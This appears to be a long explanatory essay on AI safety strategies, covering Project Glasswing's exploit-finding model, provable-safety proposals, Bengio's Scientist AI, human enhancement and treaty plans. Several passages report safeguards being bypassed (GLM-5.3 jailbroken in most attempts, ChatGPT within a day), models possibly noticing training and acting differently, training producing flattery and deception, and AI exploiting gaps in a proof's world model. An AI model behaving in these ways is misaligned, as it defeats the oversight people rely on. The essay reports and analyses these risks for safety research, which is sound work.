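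Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, half of them in rooms with lamps. If the lamps prevent 98 per cent of the infections in those rooms, each person still infects about 1.5 others, and the epidemic keeps growing. To stop it on their own, the lamps would have to cover the rooms where more than two thirds of infections happen. If masks and staying at home prevented 40 per cent of the remaining infections, the figure would fall from 1.5 to 0.9 and the epidemic would shrink. Lamps could therefore be very valuable as one of several defences, but they would do little against a disease that spreads through food, water or insects.

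### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. The model was unusually good at building exploits, which are programs that use a flaw in software to attack it, and Anthropic did not sell it to the public.

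British government researchers confirmed that the model was dangerous in some conditions. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the network, so the test could not show whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

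Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published in May, reported that the partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in a previous version. Progress was slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

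Outside reviewers disagreed about how much of this was due to the new model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped* (2026) put Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits about seven months ahead of the previous trend. Its advantage in finding flaws was less clear, because the partners were also spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used data-transfer program that people had already checked with other AI tools. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details.

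By November, the number of findings had grown much faster than the number of fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. In the previous two months, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. More than 1,600 findings were duplicates.

Most of the 37,966 findings were only candidates. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside experts had reviewed 6,376 of them. The 217 fixes are more fairly measured against the 5,087 findings that Anthropic listed as disclosed to maintainers, which puts the share fixed at about 4 per cent. A later count in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives 629 fixes for the same 5,087 flaws, or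 about 12 per cent. By either count, most of the known flaws in open-source software apparently remained.

Anthropic did not have enough people to check what its models found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes how the company began letting maintainers request scans and check the results themselves. Curl's maintainer examined 34 reports and found that 19 did not describe security flaws. The same model was therefore much more useful to Mozilla, which had paid staff to repair its own code, than to volunteers, who received extra work.

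The head start was also short. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations and predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. The Chinese company Zhipu released one sooner, the open-weight GLM-5.3, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts.

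Blanco also reports that by early October, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to it. That is mildly reassuring, but attackers rarely announce which model they used.

### Where the defences stop

Mythos Preview helps defenders partly by building exploits for suspected flaws. If it succeeds, the flaw is probably real, and defenders don't waste time on a false alarm. But an attacker can use the same exploit to break in, so access to the model favours defenders only while attackers lack it, or if defenders can repair flaws faster than attackers can use them.

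That second race is speeding up. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that different AI models increasingly find the same flaws, so keeping a flaw secret for 90 days no longer gives much protection. From January 2027, Anthropic will normally publish serious flaws after 30 days, whether or not anyone has fixed them. Some flaws in power stations and other critical systems take longer to repair, so it will negotiate separate deadlines for those.

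Other uses of AI favour defenders more clearly. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) describes work on 25 open-source projects to reduce the code an attacker can reach. If a program no longer accepts an obsolete file type, for example, attackers cannot exploit flaws in the code that read it, including flaws nobody has found.

Anthropic hopes that defenders will eventually gain a permanent advantage in computer security. Even if they do, they may not gain one in biology. A programmer can copy one fix to a billion computers almost for free, but a vaccine has to reach people one at a time. A virus can also spread to millions before scientists have designed a vaccine. Nuclear weapons favour the attacker even more, because a few missiles that get through can destroy several cities. Each technology needs its own defences, and there may be no time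 to develop them for a new one.

None of these tools would prevent somebody from building a superintelligence, but they might make it harder for one to take over. Buterin's defences cover three ways it might try, which are hacking computers, creating a disease and persuading people. A superintelligence might think of a fourth, or find weaknesses that the defences' less intelligent designers had missed. The tools would be more useful against AI of roughly human ability and people who misuse it. Anyone who relies on them still needs another way to deal with superintelligence.

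### Choosing embryos

Some people hope that more intelligent humans could find that way. The best-understood method is embryo selection. A couple creates several embryos through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a laboratory reads their DNA, and the couple implants the one with the highest predicted intelligence.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated the possible gains in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and so a variance of 225. Suppose that half of this variance comes from genetic differences whose effects simply add up. Embryos from the same parents vary about half as much as unrelated people do, which leaves a variance of about 56 and a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the best of ten embryos gains

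1.54 × 7.5 = 11.5 IQ points.

This assumes that the predictor detects every relevant genetic difference. Real predictors miss most of them. If a predictor explains a fraction R² of the variance in IQ, and works as well between siblings as between strangers, the average gain is

(expected best of n draws) × √R² × 15 ÷ √2.

| Number of embryos | Predictor explains 5% | Predictor explains 15% | Predictor explains 50%, as in the theoretical case |
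|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 points | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 10.3 | 18.8 |

Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that couples could expect to gain about 2.5 points with the technology of the time. Predictors have since improved, and in 2024 the *Guardian* reported that an American company, Heliospect, was offering prospective customers more than six points from a choice of ten embryos. By the formula above, that would require a predictor explaining about 14 per cent of the variance. Such a predictor is possible, but Heliospect's figure was a sales claim, and predictors often work less well between siblings because they partly measure differences in family background. Many IVF patients also have fewer than ten healthy embryos, and the one they choose may not lead to a birth.

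A small rise in average IQ causes a proportionally larger rise in the number of people with very high IQs. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If average parents selected from ten embryos using a predictor that explains 15 per cent of the variance, their children would be about three times as likely to reach that level. With the theoretical predictor, they would be about five times as likely. Neither predictor would produce anyone more intelligent than the cleverest people alive today, unless very clever parents used the method in large numbers.

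Shulman and Bostrom also considered repeating embryo selection in a laboratory. Scientists would turn cells from the best embryo into eggs and sperm, use those to make new embryos, and select again. Ten rounds might in theory add more than 100 IQ points without waiting for anyone to grow up. As of 2025, nobody had made working human eggs and sperm from stem cells. The calculation also assumes that genetic effects keep adding up far beyond any level humans have reached, which nobody has tested.

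### Objections to selecting for intelligence

The European Society of Human Genetics has called this kind of embryo screening unproven and unethical. One worry is that rich parents would buy advantages for their children that others could not afford. Most volunteers in the underlying studies were European, so the predictors work best for people of European descent, and selection could widen differences between ethnic groups. Many people see it as a return to eugenics, although parents, not the state, would make the choice. Genes that raise test scores may also have other effects, since some variants associated with longer education are also associated with a slightly higher chance of autism or bipolar disorder.

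Supporters answer that parents already try to give their children advantages through schools and nutrition, and that clinics could subsidise the tests. These answers address some of the unfairness but not the medical uncertainty. If using a common predictor turned out to have a harmful side effect, doctors might not discover it until thousands of children had grown up.

Even if parents accepted all this, a child conceived in 2027 would probably not start doing research until about 2053, and might choose another career. In the simple timing model, with its background risk of 0.2 per cent a year, a 25-year wait reduces humanity's chance of survival by about 5 per cent. If the risk from building superintelligence would otherwise stay at 20 per cent, the new researchers would have to reduce it to less than about 16 per cent to make the wait worthwhile. That target is not very demanding, but the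 calculation assumes that nobody builds superintelligence in the meantime.

### Brain emulation

Brain emulation might be quicker. It would mean scanning someone's brain in enough detail to simulate it on a computer. The computer could then run many copies of that person, perhaps much faster than a living brain. Each copy would presumably begin with the original's memories and values.

Scientists are a long way from doing this for a human. In 2024 an international team published a map of all the connections in an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Other researchers used the map to build a simple simulation that correctly predicted how some of the neurons respond when the fly tastes sugar. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, with about 500 million connections. In 2026 the company Eon Systems linked a simulated fly brain to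 a simulated body, which walked, groomed itself and fed. But the company had to decide how signals from the brain should control the body, and separate software handled the details of walking, so this was not a complete copy of a fly.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, over 600,000 times as many as the fly's. The human brain's volume is more than a million cubic millimetres, and a 2024 map of one cubic millimetre takes up 1.4 petabytes, about as much as 1,400 ordinary laptops can store. Even a complete map of connections may not be enough to simulate a brain. Biologists mapped all 302 neurons of a small worm in 1986, but nobody has built a simulation that reliably behaves like the worm, partly because the map does not show how strong each connection is or how it changes with experience.

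AI could speed up this research, since much of the work is tracing neurons through images. But neuroscientists might learn enough from the scans to build powerful AI before they could copy a person. An accurate emulation could also be dangerous, because whoever owned the computer could make a million copies of it, change them or force them to work.

### Enhancement during a ban

Yudkowsky and Soares favour making humans more intelligent while a ban keeps anyone from building superintelligence. Yudkowsky writes in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI* that they both hope for "wonderful transhumanist futures".

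Their case for enhancement starts from the difficulty of alignment. They think today's researchers keep proposing plans that would fail, and cannot tell in advance that they would. Much more intelligent people might see the flaws before anyone tried the plan, which is essential if the first failure is fatal. An enhanced human would also be easier to trust than a new kind of machine. A child with a favourable selection of ordinary human genes still has a human brain, so nobody has to invent a way to give them human feelings, and they grow up among people who can get to know them.

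This gives the ban a purpose and a possible end, which answers Bostrom's worry that people might extend it forever. But enhancement would take decades to produce results and does nothing to stop superintelligence in the meantime, so the plan relies almost entirely on the ban until then. Critics doubt that any ban would last that long. Faster methods, such as editing the genes in an adult's brain, might shorten the wait, but nobody has shown that they would raise intelligence or be safe.

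Other critics question what enhanced people would do. Intelligence does not make anyone kind or cautious, and the physicists who built the atomic bomb were among the most gifted people of their time. Nielsen warns that brain implants and other enhancements might help against a rogue superintelligence but also create new opportunities for misuse. A more intelligent terrorist could design a more dangerous virus. A government that feared its rivals might also select or edit children for loyalty as well as intelligence, or put its cleverest graduates to work on the superintelligence that the ban was meant to prevent.

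## 2023 to 2026: Provable limits and AI without goals

Some researchers hope to prove in advance that an AI will behave well, by placing limits on it that hold whatever it tries to do. Others hope to train an AI without goals, so that it has no reason to misbehave.

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro called proof "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI". They wanted developers to build AI that provably meets requirements set by people. Nobody would have to understand how the AI works, as long as it supplied a proof that each action it recommended was safe.

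The word "only" is easy to defend if a guarantee means a proof, because no amount of testing can prove an AI safe. But this does not show that anyone can follow the path. An AI that nobody has proved safe may still be safe, though Tegmark and Omohundro think people should want much more confidence in advance.

### The three parts of a guarantee

Tegmark, Omohundro and 15 others explained the following year what such a proof would need. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe three parts:

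- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** checks a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. Where nobody can find a full proof, it may instead give an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

They want all this because tests can miss serious faults. OpenAI's ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users found ways round its safety measures within a day of its release. Bridges became much safer once engineers understood the theory better. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the rate later fell below 0.4 per cent.

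A water tank shows how the parts fit together. Suppose an AI decides every minute whether to run the pump that fills a tank, and tries to buy electricity when it is cheap. The specification is that the water must stay between 1 and 9 metres deep. The world model says that the pump adds 0.5 metres a minute, that households use between 0 and 0.3 metres a minute, and that the depth sensor is accurate to within 0.1 metres. A simple monitor overrules the AI when the tank is nearly full or nearly empty:

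| Sensor reading | Pump | True depth | Change over the next minute | Depth a minute later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 8.3 m | Monitor turns it off | 8.2 to 9 m | −0.3 to 0 m | 7.9 to 9 m |
| 1.5 to 8.3 m | AI decides | 1.4 to 8.4 m | −0.3 to +0.5 m | 1.1 to 8.9 m |
| Below 1.5 m | Monitor turns it on | 1 to 1.6 m | +0.2 to +0.5 m | 1.2 to 2.1 m |

If the depth starts between 1 and 9 metres, it is still in that range a minute later in all three cases, so it stays there for ever. The proof does not depend on how the AI thinks, so it would hold even if the AI wanted to flood the town.

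It would not hold if firefighters drew off 0.7 metres a minute, because the level would then fall even with the pump running. The specification also leaves out water quality, so an AI that could add chemicals might poison everyone without violating it.

Small doubts about the model matter more over time. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a proof covering n steps guarantees safety with a probability of only (1 − ε)^n. The tank's controller makes 525,600 decisions a year. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of safety over a year is about 59 per cent. An ε of one in a billion would raise that to 99.95 per cent.

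The paper also ranks world models by how much safety they would provide. A simulator that nobody can inspect ranks low. Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics rank higher still. Specifications range from the impressions of human judges to a complete account of everything people want. Engineers already write good specifications for drones and medical devices. Writing one for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice is much harder, because whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next.

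### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that most of the world is not like a water tank, because physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set of symbolic rules from which a computer could predict what will happen. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions. Engineers have known about these limits for decades, and Dickson was puzzled that leading advocates of proof had mostly dismissed them.

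Zac Hatfield-Dodds made a similar complaint about biology in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thought some proposals would in effect require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Goertzel, who proposed the AI Nanny, had doubts even about physics. He warned, in a passage quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), that a safety proof might become irrelevant the next time physicists revised their theories.

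Goertzel's worry is the easiest to answer. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current physics is extremely accurate under familiar conditions, and that a specification can forbid the AI from leaving those conditions. No new theory is likely to change how a pump fills a tank. Dickson's point about data is harder to answer, because they concede that even perfect physics would not reveal whether a molecule is poisonous, which depends on facts about human cells.

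They have three replies to the general complaint that the world is too complicated. One is that a model can include its own uncertainty by allowing for everything people might do, without predicting what they will do. The tank's model, for example, allows for any water use up to 0.3 metres a minute. This approach works well when people can do only a few relevant things. But if a chemistry adviser's model has to allow for any reader being a poisoner, hardly any useful answer will be provably safe.

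They also argue that an AI able to threaten humanity would have to predict the results of complicated plans, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But an attacker needs to understand only one of the weaknesses that a proof of safety has to cover. Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a real advantage for the owners of the tank, who then know that they have to maintain the pump and the sensor, but it does not keep either of them working.

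Omohundro answered Dickson in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He pointed out that nobody needs a method that can verify every possible program, because engineers can design their systems to be easy to verify. The impossibility of such a method is a common objection. Young reports in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified kinds of self-verification belong to a class of problems with no known fast general solution. Engineers can try to avoid the hard cases here too, but they can redesign only the software, not the people and germs it affects. Another commenter liked the idea of software that carries its own proofs but found the proposals "wildly unrealistic".

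### The Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded an attempt to find out. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme was backed by £59 million. David Dalrymple, the lead author of the 2024 paper, ran it at first. He planned to show that advanced AI, placed behind a "gatekeeper" that required mathematical guarantees of safety, could do valuable work in settings such as power grids. He hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade the world to allow powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

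In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI for this. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought that AI companies would soon produce many of the necessary abilities anyway, and that ARIA would probably have found no team worth funding. ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools for writing models, specifications and proofs.

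Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple, writes in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that the programme also changed course because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme, which ends in 2027, now aims to make society more resilient, starting with computer security. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Their targets include systems for containing AI agents and the code on millions of Android devices.

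This aim is more modest and has a better record. HACMS, an earlier American military programme, built software with proven components, which withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Writing such proofs took a great deal of work, which grew quickly with the size of the system. AI could greatly reduce that work. A proof can also rule out a whole class of flaws, including those nobody has found, which the searches in Project Glasswing could not do.

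The programme's results should be fairly easy to reuse. Dalrymple suggested a proven firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems, and any country could copy one and check the proof for itself. A proof about how a particular power grid behaves would be harder to reuse, because another country's grid would need its own world model. But the revised programme mostly protects other systems from attack, whereas the original was meant to restrain powerful AI everywhere.

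### Machine-checked mathematics

In his reply to Dickson, Omohundro expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human with a PhD by 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

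Reading the proof at one line a second for eight hours a day would take more than a year and a half, but nobody has to read it because Lean's checking program checks it. People only have to trust that program and make sure that the theorem it checked is the one they care about. Confirming the match is easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because its statement is short and mathematicians have long agreed on what it means.

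A proof that an AI is safe has a much longer statement, because it includes the world model and the definition of harm:

| | Riemann hypothesis | Water tank | Medical adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None | Pump, sensor and water use | Human bodies, and what people do with advice |
| Specification | A short mathematical statement | Depth between 1 and 9 metres | No harmful advice |
| What people must check | That the statement is the right one | That the equipment works as described | Both of the above, with no agreed definition of harm |

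Finding and checking long proofs is therefore much less of an obstacle than it was when Dickson wrote. This progress has not made it easier to describe a human body or a society accurately enough to prove something useful about it, because a theorem about prime numbers needs no such description. Ammann similarly argues that as proofs become easier, trust in a result depends more on its specifications and assumptions, which people still have to inspect.

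Better provers may even make mistaken assumptions more dangerous. An AI that searches for the cheapest plan with a valid safety proof will tend to exploit whatever the world model leaves out. The tank's AI might save money by switching the pump on and off every minute as electricity prices change. The proof allows this, but the constant switching could wear out the pump until it no longer adds the 0.5 metres a minute that the world model assumes.

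### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on AI, also co-wrote the 2024 paper. His own design relies less on proofs about particular actions and more on how developers train the AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI can be a dangerous agent only if it has intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goals. The paper proposes keeping the intelligence, removing the goals and leaving the AI with very few ways to affect the world.

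The result is a *Scientist AI*, whose central part, the predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, someone enters the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the predictor returns 0.05. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit, in 2025 to build the system.

This resembles the oracles of 2012, but their designers mostly asked how to contain a superintelligence that already existed. Bengio wants to train the AI so that it never develops preferences. He proposes using it to help scientists with their research, to check the actions of AI agents, and to help people build superintelligence more safely. So he does not rule out superintelligence, although the first two uses do not depend on anyone building it.

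### How the predictor would learn

Language models first learn to continue text written by people, and may pick up human aims such as self-preservation. Developers then reward the models for answers that people like, which encourages flattery and sometimes deception. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose two changes.

The first is to separate facts from claims. Measurements and proven theorems go into the training data as facts. Almost everything else goes in as a record that a particular person or organisation said it. The predictor then has to infer why they said it, and the possible explanations must always include that the claim is true.

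For example, suppose a company says that its new drug is safe, and the predictor starts by giving this a probability of 50 per cent. Companies always say this about safe drugs, but they also say it about 80 per cent of unsafe ones. The company's claim should therefore raise the probability only to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.4), or about 56 per cent, whereas an AI that imitated the company would repeat that the drug is safe. If an independent laboratory then reports that the drug is safe, and such laboratories say this about 90 per cent of safe drugs and 10 per cent of unsafe ones, the probability rises to about 92 per cent.

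The second change is that training never rewards the predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who forecasts that his own team will lose and then plays badly to make the forecast come true. An AI trained on the success of its published forecasts might learn to do something similar. The predictor would instead learn from a fixed set of data, and nobody could choose between versions of it by how their forecasts had turned out. Bengio and colleagues call this *consequence invariance*.

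A guardrail then filters the answers. It uses the predictor to estimate how likely some specified harm is if the user sees the answer and if the user does not. If the difference is too great, the system withholds the answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55 per cent, but also estimates a 30 per cent chance that revealing this would lead to harm, so the user gets no answer.

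Many individually acceptable answers could still add up to a disaster. Suppose the guardrail allows any answer that raises the risk of a catastrophe by up to 1 per cent of its current value. If the effects compound, a thousand such answers could multiply the risk by 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, turning a one-in-a-million risk into a 2 per cent risk. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the need to limit the total risk as well as the risk from each answer, but leave the method to future work.

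### The convergence argument

The training has one best solution, which is to give every statement its Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from the data and the predictor's starting assumptions. At that point, the predictor cannot adjust an answer to influence anyone. More computing power should bring it closer to this solution, so it should become more honest as it becomes more capable. Bengio and colleagues contrast this with current models, some of which have become more deceptive with more training.

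This argument holds only if training actually approaches the best solution and the posterior reflects the danger. If the data contain nothing about some new kind of weapon, an honest predictor may give the danger a low probability and let a harmful answer through. The argument also assumes unlimited computing power, which no real predictor will have.

The 2026 paper therefore adds a theorem about imperfect predictors. It calls a predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, using it would raise the odds of a chosen harm by more than a set amount. The theorem states that

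chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

In the paper, R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous before training, within any group that makes about the same amount of error overall. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

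Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a serious harm would require many mistakes in the same direction. In their example, a mental-health chatbot slowly damages 100 people through 100 crucial replies to each, so the guardrail would have to miss the danger 10,000 times. If one predictor in 100 made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors that made all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

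But mistakes often have a common cause. A predictor that wrongly classed flattery as harmless might misjudge all 10,000 replies. If one predictor in 100 made that error, R would be about 1 per cent. The paper does not assume independence, and says that its estimate could fail if the harmful errors lay in a direction that training barely penalises.

Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Researchers could show that R is large by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find any would not prove that R is small. Sampling untrained networks would not help much either, since hardly any are as accurate as a trained one. The theorem is a useful list of what has to be true, but it does not yet give a reliable probability.

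### LawZero's results so far

LawZero began in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*. The governments of Canada and Germany have since given it 300 million Canadian dollars, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). In July 2026 the chip company Nvidia donated computing power, which LawZero plans to use to train and evaluate the main parts of the system at scale (LawZero, 2026).

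Most of the published work is theory. The 2026 paper specifies what the method for separating facts from claims must achieve but does not supply a finished method, and it leaves its main assumptions to be tested in later experiments. In the accompanying announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero describes the argument as a formal case that depends on assumptions and is "not an absolute guarantee".

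In an experiment published by LawZero, researchers disturbed an existing language model's internal activity while it read one sentence of a text, then asked it which sentence it had been reading at the time. Models from three families could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Some could also learn to distinguish a kind of disturbance that developers use in training from a kind they sometimes add when the model is in use. A model might therefore be able to notice that it is in training and behave differently. The experiment supports Bengio's worries about current AI but does not test his alternative.

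### Whether goals could still emerge

A predictor that understands the world has to understand people and other agents, including their plans and lies, so something inside it might start to pursue a goal even though nobody rewarded that. Bengio and colleagues reply that, to pursue a goal, the predictor would have to keep distorting its answers without becoming less accurate overall, and that training would not help it find the right distortions. It would also have no memory to carry a plan from one question to the next.

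They have the predictor state the reasons for its estimates in ordinary language, and training penalises inconsistent reasons. But they admit that the network might contain beliefs it cannot express in words, so people could not be sure of finding a hidden goal this way.

Consequence invariance does not rule out all steering either. Roughly, it means that if two futures are equally likely on past evidence, the predictor should treat them the same way. Suppose a number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step, and the predictor's forecasts slightly affect which way it goes. A consequence-invariant predictor could not steer the number towards 5 from both sides, because it would have to treat −5 the same way. As the paper points out, it could still steer the number towards zero, because swapping up and down leaves zero unchanged.

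It may also be hard to keep consequences out of the process. LawZero can refuse to pick the version whose forecasts worked out best, but its customers may compare several predictors and stop paying for the less successful ones. If companies then copied the predictors that customers kept, customers would in effect be selecting predictors by their consequences. This feedback would be slower and weaker than the rewards developers use to train agents, so the design may still be much safer than those agents.

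### Users and rivals

A user could turn a perfectly honest predictor into an agent. A simple program could repeatedly ask the predictor what a skilled person would do next to reach some goal, carry out the most promising answer and report the result back. Bengio and colleagues raised this problem themselves in 2025, along with the risk that someone would use the predictor to design a biological weapon. The guardrail might block such answers, but anyone with a copy of the system could remove the guardrail. Tool AI had the same weakness. LawZero is also studying how to build agents around the predictor, and the 2026 theorem does not cover those agents.

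Competitors also don't have to use the design. LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies can attach to their existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. This is easier to sell than a replacement for those models, and a company might want it to prevent expensive mistakes. But if an agent takes 10,000 harmless actions a day and the guardrail wrongly blocks 1 per cent of them, the company faces 100 interruptions a day. Hatfield-Dodds similarly objected that replacing general AI with proven software would be uncompetitive.

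Bengio and colleagues say that the guardrail must also be at least as capable as the AI it checks, or the AI may find a way round it. A guardrail for superintelligent agents would therefore have to be superintelligent too. If nobody built such agents, a much weaker guardrail would be enough, so the design would be easier to use in a world that had already agreed to limit AI capabilities.

Guardrails and gatekeepers can work only if developers install them. Bengio and colleagues conclude that technical measures are not enough without laws and international treaties, and by September 2026 Bengio was calling for controls on AI similar to those on nuclear weapons.

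## 2023 to 2025: Treaties to prohibit superintelligence and keep weaker AI

People had been drafting such controls since 2023, though the campaign began with a simpler request. In March of that year, just over a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI laboratory to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 27,000 people had signed it by early May, but the laboratories carried on.

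Later that year Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a legal limit instead. Nobody can reliably predict how powerful an AI will be before training it, but developers can count the operations, or individual calculations, that the training takes. Members of Miotti's treaty would prohibit any AI trained with more than 10^24 operations and regulate any trained with more than 10^21. They would also ban human-level AI, however little computing it needed. The limit covered owning and using an AI as well as building one, so it would have outlawed GPT-4, whose training took more than 10^25 operations. Members would review the limits every year, because better algorithms would let developers do more with the same number of operations. An international agency could lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that people could build such systems safely.

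In 2024 Miotti and three co-authors published *A Narrow Path*, a longer plan to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, summarises it in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) as sending all the most advanced AI development through a single international body. He endorsed the plan but thought it needed even more political will than his own.

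The idea of a ban became much better known in the autumn of 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September, and in October tens of thousands of people signed the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only with strong public support and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and keep control. Because public support is a separate condition, scientific consensus alone would not be enough to end the ban.

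None of these proposals would necessarily forbid superintelligence for ever. Most are delays without a fixed end.

### Where autonomy, generality and intelligence meet

Aguirre wanted to keep most kinds of AI. He argues that AI is most dangerous when it combines three properties:

- **Autonomy.** The system can carry out long tasks in the real world without much human oversight, or somebody could easily make it do so.
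- **Generality.** It can do many kinds of task, including some that nobody trained it for.
- **Intelligence.** It matches human experts at the tasks it does best.

A self-driving car has autonomy, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has intelligence. Neither can do much outside its own field. A system with all three properties could replace people altogether, and could pursue a plan in any field without anyone's help. Aguirre would therefore make the rules stricter as the properties accumulate:

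| Tier | Systems | Example | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong in none of the three | A simple chatbot | No requirements | No requirements |
| 1 | Strong in one | AlphaFold, GPT-4 | No requirements | Evidence of safety, depending on the use |
| 2 | Strong in two | OpenAI's o3 | Registration | Evidence of safety and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | None in early 2025 | Official approval of a safety plan | A guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm, and an off-switch nobody can remove |
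| 4 | Any system above the compute caps | None in early 2025 | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The caps are 10^27 operations for training an AI and 10^20 operations a second for running one. Reaching the second cap would take about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Developers could not evade the training cap by training a small model on a large model's answers, because the small model's total would include the operations that went into the large one.

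Aguirre would build much of the enforcement into the chips. A chip could stop working unless its licence was renewed, or connect only to chips on an approved list. Inspectors could also check a chip's location by timing its replies to a monitoring station. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the station. Companies that built a tier 3 system would also be liable for any harm it did, even if nobody could show they had been careless.

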